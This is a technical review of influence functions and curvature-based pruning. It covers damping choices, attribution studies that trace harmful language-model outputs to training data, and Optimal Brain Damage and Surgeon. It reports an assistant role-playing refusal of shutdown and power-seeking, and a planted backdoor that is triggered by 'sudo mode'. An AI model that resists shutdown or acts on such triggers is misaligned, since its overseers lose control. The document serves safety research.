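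With heavy factored damping, an influence score would mostly compare gradients after adjusting for common input activations. The score might still rank documents usefully, but researchers could not use the PBRF to justify it, because the PBRF's distance penalty corresponds to λI and not to the extra terms. Once they have the eigenvalues of A and S, they can avoid those terms with little extra computation by adding λ directly to each product of one eigenvalue from A and one from S. With EK-FAC, they can add λ to each corrected eigenvalue instead.

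### What researchers should report about λ

The value of λ means little without the scale of the curvature matrix. If one team averages the loss over 1,000 examples and another sums it, the second team's eigenvalues are 1,000 times larger, so λ = 0.01 for the first is equivalent to λ = 10 for the second. Researchers should state which matrix they damped, how they normalised the loss, whether they added λ to the whole matrix or to each factor, and the value for each layer if λ varies. Reporting the effective dimension would also make studies easier to compare, because it does not change when the loss and λ are rescaled together.

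A reader also needs the settings that act as damping or interact with it: the solver's step size, number of steps and batch size, any eigenvalue threshold, and the projection dimension. Heo and colleagues, for example, report a projection dimension of 16 but no λ for their selection of training data for Llama-3.1-8B. Reporting these settings can also expose mistakes. Klochkov and Liu report a step size of 0.003 for their comparison of sentences, three times the maximum they recommend for that model. Given their estimate of the largest eigenvalue, the solver should have diverged, so one of the figures is probably wrong or does not apply to that experiment.

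If researchers chose the λ with the highest LDS on the same queries they report, the LDS overstates how well the method would do on new ones. If they chose the λ that ranked the most plausible documents highest, the plausibility of those documents is no longer independent evidence for the attribution.

The most useful check is to repeat the attribution with λ ten times smaller and ten times larger, and again with the plain gradient dot product. This takes little extra computation with EK-FAC, because the fitted eigenvectors and eigenvalues can be reused. An iterative solver has to run again and may need many more steps at the smaller λ. If a document stays near the top in every run, the choice of λ does not explain its rank. If its rank or the sign of its score changes, the researchers need separate evidence for their λ before claiming that the document contributed to a harmful output.

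## Tracing harmful outputs of language models to training data

Influence functions can help find the training data behind a language model's harmful behaviour, but the evidence is better for groups of documents than for single ones. In fine-tuning experiments from 2026, removing the examples with the highest influence scores made models misbehave less, and removing those with the lowest scores made them misbehave more. In one of these experiments, EK-FAC did only slightly better than a method that ignores curvature. How researchers defined the behaviour they were tracing seems to have mattered more than whether the method used curvature.

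### Influence functions on models with up to 52 billion parameters

Until 2023, nobody had applied influence functions to a model with more than 300 million parameters. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied them to four Anthropic language models, the largest with 52 billion parameters. Several of their queries were outputs in which an AI assistant role-played as a dangerous AI, for example by refusing to consent to being shut down. For each query, they looked for the pretraining text that would most raise the probability of the assistant's answer, given the user's prompt.

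Grosse and colleagues approximated the curvature with EK-FAC for the MLP layers, which hold most of a transformer's parameters, and left out the attention layers. Because the same weights apply to every token, the gradient of a sequence is a sum over its tokens. Grosse and colleagues estimated EK-FAC's directions as if the tokens were independent, then used the summed gradients to measure the curvature along each direction. For the largest model, they also split each of the two K-FAC matrices into two blocks to save memory. On the 810-million-parameter model, this split changed the scores only slightly.

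They set the damping in each layer to a tenth of that layer's mean eigenvalue. This deals with the scale problem from the previous section, because λ then scales with the loss. It also gives far lighter damping than some other studies use. Klochkov and Liu estimated mean eigenvalues between 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ and 8.2 × 10⁻⁵ for three language models, so their λ of 5 was at least 60,000 times the mean. Relative to the mean eigenvalue, that is more than half a million times as much damping. The models were different, and Klochkov and Liu averaged over all parameters instead of within each layer, but these differences are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

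With EK-FAC in place, most of the remaining computation went into searching for influential sequences. Each candidate sequence needs its own gradient, so scanning the whole pretraining corpus would take about as much computation as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues tried two shortcuts. The first used TF-IDF, a standard search technique that ranks texts higher when they share rare words with the query, to pick 10,000 candidates. This biases the results towards shared wording and can hide more abstract influences. The second compressed the query gradients so that hundreds fitted in memory at once. They could then compute each training gradient once and use it for every query, and they scanned at least 10 million unfiltered sequences of 512 tokens. They probably still missed some sequences with higher scores, because this was only a fraction of the corpus.

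They also set aside sequences whose estimated influence came from only a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. They don't know whether the scores of these sequences are errors or reflect real influence. The remaining top sequences look relevant partly because of this filter, so their relevance is weaker evidence that the scores are correct.

To check the scores more directly, Grosse and colleagues compared them with the PBRF, which describes a network that stays close to its current weights and predictions. They used small regression networks, image classifiers and the 810-million-parameter language model. In every case, EK-FAC's scores correlated with the PBRF about as well as scores from LiSSA, the usual iterative solver, and better than plain gradient products. For the language model, they had to approximate the PBRF by running many optimisation steps. They did not run this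 check on the three larger models or compare any scores with actual retraining.

### Which conclusions depend on exact scores

One of the study's most consistent findings is that influence becomes more abstract in larger models. For the shutdown output, the 20 most influential training sequences for the smallest model shared short strings with it, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the top sequences shared a theme of survival or farewell. In one, a spaceship's computer pleads with its crew to stay, and in another, a man is close to death in a desert.

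This finding does not need exact scores, because it compares the kinds of text ranked highest for small and large models. Moderate errors would reorder each model's list, but they would not replace text that shares the query's themes with text that shares its strings. The finding does require the errors to be similar in small and large models, which Grosse and colleagues did not check. Accounting for curvature in some way also seems necessary, because the sequences ranked highest by plain gradient product had no noticeable relationship to the queries.

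The finding that influence depends on word order also looks robust to errors in the curvature. Grosse and colleagues wrote synthetic training sentences about an invented first president, Zorald Pfaff. The sentences strongly influenced the model's ability to complete "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" only if the name came after the office. When the name came first, deleting the office left the influence score unchanged, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. Reversing the order of English texts and their Mandarin translations cut their influence on a translation query by at least a factor of ten. An approximation would have to be very poor to create differences this large. However, the scores describe only small changes around the final weights, and Grosse and colleagues caution that models might generalise across word orders during real training in ways that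 influence functions don't capture.

Their conclusion that typical outputs draw on many sequences is more fragile, because it depends on the size of the scores. A score of 1 means that one more copy of a sequence would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7. None of the eight queries they plotted for the largest model had a sequence with a score above 1, and scores above 0.1 were rare. If EK-FAC made every score ten times too small, one more copy of a sequence with a score of 0.1 would actually multiply the probability by about 2.7. The scores could have this error and still correlate highly with the PBRF, because correlation, like the LDS, doesn't change when every score is too small by the same factor.

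The study's conclusions about layers depend on the approximation. The exact inverse mixes layers, so a score computed with it does not separate cleanly by layer. EK-FAC treats layers as separate, so the score becomes a sum with one term per layer. From these terms, Grosse and colleagues found that influence is spread evenly across the network on average, and that the middle layers account for the most abstract patterns. However, EK-FAC ignores coupling between layers, which grew with depth in the small networks that Hong and colleagues studied.

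For the outputs about shutdown and seeking power, the highest-scoring training sequences for the largest model were mostly science fiction about humanlike AI and articles about the risks of powerful AI. Grosse and colleagues concluded that the assistant was imitating such text, not planning to protect itself. They call this weak evidence against planning, because a general ability to plan could draw on many sequences, none of which would stand out. They also computed the scores on pretrained models smaller than the fine-tuned assistant that gave the answers, so the results may explain how such answers became available to a model, but not why the assistant gave them. An auditor could reasonably treat imitation as the leading explanation, but could not use these scores to rule out a drive for self-preservation.

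### A test with known harmful examples

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested influence functions on language models after planting harmful examples in their fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned two open chat models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, on a mix of benign instructions and 20 harmful requests with compliant answers. They trained only low-rank adapters, small matrices added to a model whose original weights stay fixed.

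The Llama model complied with 0.24 per cent of other harmful requests before fine-tuning, 0.48 per cent after fine-tuning on benign data alone, and 90.48 per cent after fine-tuning on the mixture. As a group, the 20 harmful examples clearly caused the change. Li and colleagues then took new harmful requests and compared four ways of ranking the training examples behind each answer:

- **Plain gradient product:** the dot product of the two gradients, with no curvature.
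- **LiSSA:** the iterative solver, stopped after ten steps.
- **DataInf:** a 2023 method by Kwon and colleagues that inverts the damped curvature of each training example separately and averages the inverses, instead of averaging first and inverting once.
- **Representation similarity:** a comparison of the model's internal activations at the last token of each text, with no gradients.

DataInf saves computation by inverting before averaging, but this can change the result a great deal. Suppose two examples have curvatures of 0 and 2 along some direction, and λ is 0.1. Averaging first gives 1/(1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.91, while DataInf averages 1/0.1 and 1/2.1, which gives about 5.24.

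In the table, accuracy is how often the top-ranked example was harmful, and coverage is the percentage of the 20 harmful examples that appeared in the top 20. The bottom row gives the expected result of random ranking.

| Method | Llama accuracy, 50% harmful | Llama accuracy, 25% harmful | Llama accuracy, 8% harmful | Llama coverage, 8% harmful | Mistral accuracy, 8% harmful | Mistral coverage, 8% harmful |
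|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient product | 95.0 | 29.2 | 0.1 | 13.4 | 21.2 | 10.7 |
| LiSSA | 95.0 | 40.8 | 0.3 | 14.3 | 21.2 | 10.8 |
| DataInf | 92.5 | 52.5 | 7.3 | 13.6 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| Representation similarity | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.7 | 51.3 | 96.0 | 16.1 |
| Random ranking | 50 | 25 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The random figures assume 60 and 230 benign examples in the more diluted mixtures, as in the paper's results table. The paper's text gives 120 and 240 instead, which would lower the first figure from 25 to 14 and barely change the second from 8.

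As harmful data fell from half of the Llama mixture to 8 per cent, LiSSA's accuracy dropped from 95.0 to 0.3 per cent and DataInf's from 92.5 to 7.3 per cent. Representation similarity kept an accuracy near 97 per cent, but its coverage fell sharply. In the most diluted Mistral mixture, its top 20 results included only about three of the 20 harmful examples. An auditor could have used it to find one harmful example but would have missed most of the others.

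LiSSA's 0.3 per cent is far worse than random ranking, so noise can't explain it. Something must have repeatedly pushed benign examples to the top. One possible cause is the length of their gradients, since a dot product grows with length. For example, if the query gradient is (1, 0), a harmful example with gradient (0.9, 0.1) has a dot product of 0.9, while a benign one with gradient (2, 10) has a dot product of 2, although its gradient points in a very different direction. Cosine similarity, which divides by the lengths, gives 0.99 for the harmful example and 0.20 for the benign one. Li and colleagues did not test this correction.

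### Whether damping explains the failure

Li and colleagues offer a different explanation. They argue that the Hessian of a model with adapters has low rank, with zero curvature in most directions. The damped inverse is then close to I/λ, a multiple of the identity matrix, and gives the same ranking as a plain gradient product. As evidence, they cite the close match between LiSSA and the plain gradient product, and pictures of simulated random matrices.

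Low rank does not have this effect on the scores. For example, a curvature matrix with 1,000 directions might have one eigenvalue of 1, another of 0.01 and the rest zero. Its mean eigenvalue is then about 0.001, so the rule of Grosse and colleagues, which Li and colleagues report following, gives a λ of about 0.0001. The damped inverse multiplies 998 directions by 10,000, one by about 99 and one by about 1, so it is almost a multiple of the identity.

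But the 998 flat directions do not affect the scores. If the GGN has zero curvature in some direction, moving the parameters that way changes none of the model's predictions on the training data, to first order. The gradients of the training examples therefore have no component in that direction. The scores depend only on the other two directions. The inverse gives these two directions weights in the ratio 99 to 1, while a plain gradient product weights them equally.

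The paper's formula for the difference between the damped inverse and I/λ is ‖H‖/λ², where ‖H‖ is the largest eigenvalue. In this example the formula gives 100 million, while the true difference is just under 10,000. The derivation uses a series that converges only if λ is larger than every eigenvalue, so the formula in effect describes the large-λ limit from the previous section, which does not depend on rank. A λ of a tenth of the mean eigenvalue is always far from that limit, because the largest eigenvalue is then at least ten times λ.

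A better explanation for the match between LiSSA and the plain gradient product is that LiSSA may have stopped long before it reached the inverse. Klochkov and Liu recommend 1,000 to 2,000 steps for models of this size, but Li and colleagues used ten. The recommendation assumes λ = 5 and covers all of a model's parameters, so adapters might need fewer steps. Still, LiSSA starts from the plain gradient, and with a step size small enough to converge, ten steps can't scale any direction more than 11 times as much as another. In the example above, the correct ratio between the two directions that matter is 99. With a very small step size, ten steps scale all directions almost equally.

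DataInf's results also count against the near-identity account. On the mixtures with 25 per cent harmful data, DataInf was much more accurate than the plain gradient product on Llama (52.5 against 29.2 per cent) and much less accurate on Mistral (7.5 against 35.0 per cent). The two methods would have had similar accuracy if DataInf's Hessian approximation had been close to a multiple of the identity.

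The paper also wrongly describes a language model's loss as strongly convex, which would guarantee positive curvature in every direction. The loss is convex in the model's outputs but not in its parameters, so strong convexity can't justify the paper's direct use of the influence formula. The two-weight network in the first section is an example of this kind of loss.

The paper's final argument is that changes in parameters do not reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful and on benign data moved the Llama model's parameters the same distance, about 0.13, but only the harmful data made it comply with harmful requests. This comparison ignores the direction of the moves. In the first section's example, the moves (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same length, but one raises the loss 19 times as much as the other. An influence score accounts for direction because it multiplies the predicted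 change in parameters by the query's gradient.

The methods that Li and colleagues tested still performed poorly. An auditor using LiSSA with ten steps on the most diluted Llama mixture would almost never have found a harmful example at the top of the list. But the damping probably wasn't the cause, and Li and colleagues didn't try EK-FAC, so their results don't show how well it would have worked.

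### Similar content and causal influence

Li and colleagues counted a ranking as correct if it put harmful examples first. They did not retrain a model without the top-ranked examples, so nobody knows whether the benign examples that LiSSA and DataInf ranked highly had any effect. Some of them may have. For an answer explaining how to commit insider trading, DataInf's top example was a list of ways to recycle paper. The harmful answer was also a numbered list of advice, and an ordinary influence score depends on the probability of every token in the answer. A benign list could therefore correctly receive a high score for making such an answer more likely, even if it did not make the model any more willing to help with crime, which is the effect an auditor is looking for.

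Representation similarity has the opposite weakness, because it finds texts that the model represents similarly to the harmful output, whether or not training on them changed the model. If a model already predicted a harmful text perfectly before fine-tuning, training on that text would produce no gradient and so have no effect, but representation similarity could still rank it first.

Representation similarity had an even larger advantage in the paper's backdoor test. Li and colleagues trained models to answer harmful requests only if the prompt ended with a trigger phrase, such as "sudo mode", and counted training examples with the same trigger as correct matches. On Llama with five different triggers, representation similarity was right every time, LiSSA 42.6 per cent of the time and DataInf 26.0 per cent. Random ranking would score about 17 per cent if the dataset had equal numbers of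 examples for each trigger and for no trigger. But examples with the same trigger also shared a distinctive style of answer, so a simple search for shared words might have done just as well.

In a separate test, the study retrained models on data that each method had selected for tasks such as recognising emotions. Data chosen by representation similarity gave better models on two of the three tasks, and all methods did about equally well on the third, simple arithmetic. This is evidence that representation similarity finds useful training data for a task, but not that it finds the causes of a harmful output.

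### Tests that removed data and retrained

Two studies from 2026 used retraining to test attributions of emergent misalignment, which occurs when training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Gonçalo Paulo and Louis Jaburi worked on both, so the studies are not fully independent.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) compares two queries for influence functions, using EK-FAC to approximate the inverse Hessian for both. The ordinary query is the gradient of one answer's probability, which depends partly on the answer's wording and format. The new query is the gradient of vᵀa, where a is the model's activations at one layer and v is a direction in those activations that represents a trait, such as being evil.

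One study fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with adapters on four datasets, each half benign and half bad. It then ranked the examples, removed those at the top or bottom, retrained, and had another language model rate the retrained model. Removing the top-ranked examples substantially reduced the unwanted trait in every setting. Training on only the top 10 to 20 per cent could make a model much more evil than training on everything. On the insecure code dataset, the rating rose about tenfold from nearly 1 per cent.

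In tests by Kowal and colleagues, trait-based queries beat ordinary influence functions on every dataset and for both traits. Both methods used the same curvature approximation, so the advantage came from the query. One example that suggests why is a violent answer about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy laws. The ordinary scores picked out training data about legal terms and tax relief, while the trait-based scores picked out data about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

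Kowal and colleagues also derived faster methods that leave out curvature. They replaced the inverse Hessian with the identity, then did the same to a matrix that describes how changing the weights on one example affects activations on another. The result is close to comparing v with the model's activations on each training example. The simplest version scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds. The methods that use gradients took about 1,170 seconds, not counting the time to fit EK-FAC. The simplest version worked well when the fine-tuning data resembled the behaviour under test, but sometimes failed when the data did not, such as when the bad data were mistakes in mathematics.

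On real chat data, the simplest version did best. A model trained on the 5 per cent of examples that this version ranked safest followed instructions as well as a model trained on all of them, and its evil rating was 0.8 instead of 2.3. The retraining results support the rankings as a whole, but they do not show how much EK-FAC contributed, because no version removed the curvature while keeping the query the same.

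Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, came closer to testing the curvature. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, on 5,900 examples of bad advice and compared rankings from EK-FAC, from the cosine similarity of gradients with no curvature, and from WildGuard, a classifier of harmful text that does not use the model. For each filtered dataset, they trained 12 models with different random seeds to reduce noise.

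They also built the query to isolate misbehaviour. They sampled ten answers to each of 44 test questions, had another model rate them, and weighted each answer's gradient by its rating minus the average for that question. These weights add up to zero, so anything common to all ten answers cancels. A numbered list in every answer, for example, would not affect the ranking. If two answers have gradients c + a and c + b and weights 1 and −1, the weighted sum is a − b, without the shared part c.

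When the model was trained on all the bad career advice, 45 per cent of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the data barely changed this. Removing the fifth with the highest influence scores lowered it to about 40 per cent, and removing the fifth with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55 per cent. Every example was harmful, so a method could not succeed just by recognising harmful content. Removing the fifth that WildGuard rated most harmful made no significant difference.

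The scores also helped predict misalignment between the two extremes. Paulo and colleagues split the data into ten equal groups by score and trained a model on each. Misalignment generally rose with the score, from about 20 percentage points below the result for random data to about 20 points above it.

Across three datasets, EK-FAC was slightly better than gradient similarity. This agrees with the earlier work on fine-tuned models that Sindlinger and colleagues cite. The design of the query may partly explain the small gap. Inverting the curvature scales down directions that are common to most text. Klochkov and Liu show that for a very simple language model that ignores word order, influence functions reduce to a form of TF-IDF, which gives common words less weight. If the query already cancels what the answers share, there is less for the curvature to correct. Paulo and colleagues did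 not test this explanation.

The study also undermines the measure that Li and colleagues used. WildGuard scored 0.9998 at separating good advice from bad, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, while EK-FAC scored 0.9171. But filtering with EK-FAC changed the model's behaviour at least as much as filtering with WildGuard. A method that is worse at recognising harmful examples can therefore be no worse at finding the examples that affect the model's behaviour.

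Influence scores transferred poorly between models. Scores from two training runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars, and sometimes negative for advice about careers and education. Filtering a model's data generally had a smaller effect when the scores came from another model. This is a reason for caution about Grosse and colleagues' findings on shutdown, which came from smaller models than the assistant that gave the answers.

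Both 2026 studies trained adapters on small datasets, so they do not validate EK-FAC for pretraining data, where curvature may matter more. Neither compared EK-FAC with a more exact solver such as ASTRA, so they don't show whether better curvature would have improved the rankings. Both also removed examples in large groups. To attribute a model's behaviour to a single document, an auditor would have to remove that document and retrain many times. This is often feasible for a fine-tuning run on a few thousand examples, and the influence scores are most useful for choosing which documents to test.

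## Choosing which weights to prune

Pruning tests a curvature approximation more directly than data attribution does, because researchers can delete a weight, measure the loss and compare it with the predicted loss without retraining. In small image networks, the diagonal approximation was often worse than fuller versions of the curvature matrix for choosing which weights to remove, although retraining can close much of the gap. In language models, the diagonal does about as well as a full layer-wise matrix when half the weights are removed, but worse when 60 per cent are. Pruning with either matrix may damage a behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests, if the text used to compute the matrix rarely calls for that behaviour.

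### Optimal Brain Damage

In 1990, Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, defined a weight's saliency as the change in training loss that deleting it would cause. Measuring this for every weight would take one evaluation of the network per weight, so they estimated it from the Taylor expansion. For a change δ in the weights, the loss changes by

gᵀδ + ½ Σₖ Hₖₖδₖ² + ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ + higher-order terms.

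Three assumptions remove everything except the sum over Hₖₖ:

- Training has reached a minimum, so the gradient g is zero.
- Deleting several weights costs the sum of what each deletion costs alone, so the terms with Hᵢⱼ drop out.
- The loss is nearly quadratic, so the higher-order terms are negligible.

Deleting weight k means δₖ = −wₖ, which gives the saliency ½Hₖₖwₖ². A weight of 2 with curvature 0.01 has a saliency of 0.02, while a weight of 0.5 with curvature 1 has a saliency of 0.125. Pruning by size alone would delete the smaller weight, even though the estimated increase in loss is about six times as large.

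Computing every Hₖₖ takes one extra backward pass, which requires about as much compute as a gradient. The full procedure deletes some low-saliency weights, retrains the network and repeats.

Le Cun and colleagues tested the rule on a network with 2,578 adjustable weights that read handwritten digits. Deleting weights in order of saliency raised the loss much less than deleting them in order of size. The predicted and actual losses agreed for the first 800 or so deletions, about 30 per cent of the weights, after which the actual loss rose faster than predicted. They attributed this to the missing interactions and the higher-order terms. Deleting 800 weights involves 800 diagonal terms but 319,600 pairs, so even weak interactions can add up. With retraining, they could delete about 1,500 weights with almost no change in performance, well beyond the point where the estimate became inaccurate.

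### Optimal Brain Surgeon

Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, dropped the diagonal assumption and let the other weights adjust. They looked for the change δ that sets weight q to zero and raises the loss least, which means minimising ½δᵀHδ subject to δ_q = −w_q. With a Lagrange multiplier μ for the constraint, the minimum satisfies Hδ = −μe_q, where e_q has a 1 in place q and zeros elsewhere. Solving for δ and choosing μ to meet the constraint gives

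δ = −(w_q/[H⁻¹]_qq) H⁻¹e_q, with saliency w_q²/(2[H⁻¹]_qq).

For the example matrix with rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), suppose both weights equal 1. When Optimal Brain Surgeon deletes the first weight, it raises the second by 0.9 to compensate. Because of this correction, it gives the first weight a saliency of 0.095, while Optimal Brain Damage gives it 0.5.

Hassibi and Stork used the Gauss-Newton form of the Hessian and built its inverse one training example at a time. They started with αI as the Hessian, with α between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴, which amounts to damping by α, and reported that the method is insensitive to the value. Light damping should affect pruning less than attribution. If the two inputs in the example were identical, deleting one weight would cause no true increase in loss, and damping would raise the estimate only to about α. An influence score can grow with 1/α along a nearly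 flat direction. Heavy damping does affect pruning, because it outweighs the curvature and the rule then ranks weights by size alone.

The clearest failure of the diagonal approximation came from a network with nine weights trained on XOR, the task of answering 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. In one trained network, pruning by size, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each selected a different weight. Deleting Optimal Brain Surgeon's choice, with its correction to the remaining weights, left the error at zero. After either of the other deletions, the network could not relearn the task. When Hassibi and Stork trained from other starting points, the simpler rules sometimes selected the right weight, but only Optimal Brain Surgeon always did. Optimal Brain Damage failed because it ignores the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian, which were often as large as the diagonal ones.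 However, a network with nine weights has little redundancy, so a wrong deletion does more harm than it would in a large network.

Hassibi and Stork also pruned networks for the MONK's problems, three benchmark tasks built on logical rules. They cut 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 without losing accuracy. They compared the pruned networks with networks trained with weight decay, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the off-diagonal entries from the benefit of pruning. In a follow-up on noisy classification tasks, *Optimal Brain Surgeon* (Hassibi, Stork and Wolff, 1993) reports that the method compares favourably with Optimal Brain Damage, whose retraining steps may worsen performance on new data.

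A low score from Optimal Brain Surgeon means that the rest of the network can compensate for losing a weight, even if the network currently uses it. The two weights in the example each score 0.095, but deleting both raises the loss by 1.9. A safety researcher who uses the scores to find the weights a behaviour depends on could miss both weights in such a pair.

### Deleting many weights at once

Hassibi and Stork deleted one weight at a time and recomputed the inverse after each deletion. Large networks have too many weights for that, so developers delete them in batches. *EigenDamage* shows that Optimal Brain Surgeon can then do worse than the diagonal rule, even with an exact inverse. Its example has three weights, all equal to 1. The first two each have curvature 1 and interact with each other at 0.99, while the third has curvature 0.5 and almost no interaction with the others.

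Optimal Brain Surgeon gives the first two weights a saliency of 0.01 each, because either can replace the other. If it deletes both, the predicted increase in loss is 0.02 and the actual increase is 1.99. Optimal Brain Damage instead deletes one of the pair and the third weight, with a predicted increase of 0.75 and an actual increase of 0.76. Recomputing the saliencies between deletions would avoid Optimal Brain Surgeon's mistake. After the first deletion, the other weight in the pair has nearly doubled in size and removing it would raise the loss much more, so the third weight is deleted next, for a total increase of about 0.26.

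*EigenDamage* avoids the problem by rotating each layer's weights into the basis of K-FAC's eigenvectors, where interactions are much weaker, and applying the diagonal rule there. In the two-weight example, the rotated directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) do not interact, so the increase in loss from deleting both is exactly the sum of the increases from deleting each. The pruned layer has a narrower intermediate step instead of scattered zeros.

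Wang and colleagues compared this with four rules that delete whole filters, the groups of weights that each produce one output channel. C-OBD adds up the diagonal saliencies within a filter, and C-OBS does the same with saliencies from K-FAC's inverse. Kron-OBD uses K-FAC to include interactions between weights in the same filter, and Kron-OBS also includes interactions between filters. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100, a 100-class version of CIFAR-10, after heavy pruning and 150 more epochs of training. Brackets show the percentage of weights left.

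| Method | VGG19 | ResNet32 | PreResNet29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 73.3 | 78.2 | 75.7 |
| C-OBD | 58.1 (2.0) | 59.5 (2.3) | 36.4 (1.4) |
| C-OBS | 58.9 (2.4) | 58.2 (8.0) | 32.8 (2.1) |
| Kron-OBD | 60.7 (2.4) | 62.4 (3.6) | 34.3 (1.4) |
| Kron-OBS | 60.7 (2.5) | 63.6 (6.4) | 33.5 (1.7) |
| EigenDamage | 65.2 (2.7) | 65.7 (4.8) | 65.1 (7.7) |

Switching from an OBD rule to its OBS counterpart had no consistent benefit, as we would expect from the three-weight example. Including interactions within filters helped on two of the three networks. EigenDamage's large lead on PreResNet29 is misleading, because it kept about four to six times as many weights there as the other methods. The fairest comparison is on VGG19, where EigenDamage led by 4.5 points.

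The losses before any further training are more direct evidence about the curvature. On CIFAR-10, EigenDamage removed 80 per cent of VGG19's weights with a negligible rise in training loss. The rules that pruned weights in the original coordinates left the networks with losses close to uniform guessing.

### Squared gradients and true deletion

For a network with millions of weights, even the diagonal of the Hessian takes some effort to compute. Theis, Korshunova and colleagues (2018), in *Faster Gaze Prediction With Dense Networks and Fisher Pruning*, replaced Hₖₖ with the average squared gradient, which is the diagonal of the empirical Fisher matrix. The saliency becomes

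(1/2N) Σₙ (wₖgₙₖ)²,

where gₙₖ is the gradient for weight k on example n. The replacement assumes that the model's predictions match the data, and the next section covers what happens when they don't.

The score most similar to Fisher pruning's comes from *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues, 2016), which derives it without using curvature. They multiply a feature map (the output of one filter) by the gradient of the loss with respect to it, average over positions, take the absolute value for each example, and average over examples. This estimates how much deleting the feature map would change the loss, in either direction.

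To test such scores, they deleted each feature map in turn and recorded the absolute change in loss. The table gives Spearman correlations, across all layers, between the ranking by this measured change and four estimates of it. The first three columns use raw scores, and the last uses the gradient score rescaled within each layer.

| Network and task | Weight size | Optimal Brain Damage | Gradient score | Gradient score, rescaled |
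|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, flower species | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| AlexNet, bird species | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| VGG-16, bird species | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| VGG-16, flower species | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.55 |

Optimal Brain Damage was far better than weight size in three cases and slightly better on ImageNet, but worse for VGG-16 on flowers. The likely causes of its errors are interactions within a feature map, the higher-order terms and the randomised method that Molchanov and colleagues used to estimate the diagonal. Interactions between feature maps can't explain the errors, because only one map was removed at a time.

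The rescaled gradient score did best on four of the five, but this doesn't show that curvature is useless. Near a minimum, a deletion's effects on individual examples cancel on average. If the effects on two examples are +0.3 and −0.3, their mean is zero, but their mean absolute value is 0.3 and half their mean square is 0.045. Molchanov and colleagues average absolute values and Fisher pruning averages squares, so both measure the spread that the diagonal of the empirical Fisher matrix captures. Theis and colleagues found that the two scores performed similarly when neither penalized computation.

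They also found that adding the signed gradient term to the saliency made pruning worse. In *WoodFisher*, Singh and Alistarh (2020) found that a gradient term improved accuracy and made it possible to prune models that had not finished training. The results may differ because the models were at different distances from a minimum. Near a minimum, the average gradient is mostly noise, but earlier in training it indicates which way the loss will move.

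### Full blocks for each layer

Two other methods keep interactions between weights, but only within manageable blocks. *Learning to Prune Deep Neural Networks via Layer-wise Optimal Brain Surgeon* (Dong, Chen and Pan, 2017) replaces the training loss with the squared change in one layer's weighted sums before the activation function. These sums are linear in the layer's weights, so the error is exactly quadratic, and its gradient is zero before pruning. Optimal Brain Damage has to assume both properties for the training loss. It also assumes that the Hessian is diagonal, which the layer-wise method doesn't need.

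The curvature is also compact because every output unit in a layer has the same matrix for its incoming weights, the average of xxᵀ over the layer's inputs x. This matrix is K-FAC's A, and the identity replaces K-FAC's gradient matrix S. The method therefore treats all of a layer's outputs as equally important, although some may hardly affect the model's answer.

Dong and colleagues prove that the error in the network's final output is at most the sum of the layers' errors, each multiplied by the norms of all later layers. A layer's norm is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. This bound is too loose to be useful for a large model. A layer of 4,096 × 4,096 weights with a typical size of 0.02 has a norm of about 82, so two such layers would multiply an earlier layer's error by about 6,700 in the bound. Dong and colleagues argue that the output grows by a similar factor, which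 would keep the relative error small, but this argument is approximate and not part of the proof.

WoodFisher uses the training loss instead and estimates its curvature with the empirical Fisher matrix. It starts from λI and adds the outer product of one gradient at a time. A standard identity updates the inverse directly:

F⁻¹ ← F⁻¹ − F⁻¹ggᵀF⁻¹/(N + gᵀF⁻¹g).

Hassibi and Stork used the same recursion, with derivatives of the outputs in place of gradients of the loss. Singh and Alistarh found that, in small networks, the empirical Fisher matrix resembled the Hessian in structure and differed mainly in scale. A difference in scale doesn't change how the weights rank.

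A few hundred gradients are usually enough for good results, but they leave many directions in which the estimated curvature is just λ. A block for 37,000 weights, estimated from 1,000 gradients, has at least 36,000 such directions. WoodFisher therefore uses measured curvature in a few directions and does something close to pruning by size in the rest.

Singh and Alistarh compared predicted and actual losses as they moved the weights of three ResNet-20 layers along the direction that prunes each layer to 50 per cent sparsity, where half its weights are zero. The predicted loss followed the actual loss closely in all three. They note that λ can make the prediction more or less conservative, so the close match may depend partly on the value of λ.

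They then pruned the network in one step without retraining, which prevents later training from repairing bad choices:

- The diagonal of the empirical Fisher matrix did worse than pruning by size at every sparsity above 30 per cent, even with 16,000 examples to estimate it.
- WoodFisher with one block per layer beat the best version of pruning by size by about 5 points of accuracy at 70 per cent sparsity and 10 points at 80 per cent.
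- Enlarging the blocks from 20 weights to whole layers improved accuracy at every step.

WoodFisher also beat K-FAC on a fully connected MNIST network when both methods kept one block per layer. Both ignored interactions between layers, so the difference came from K-FAC's Kronecker factorisation or from how each method estimated and damped the blocks.

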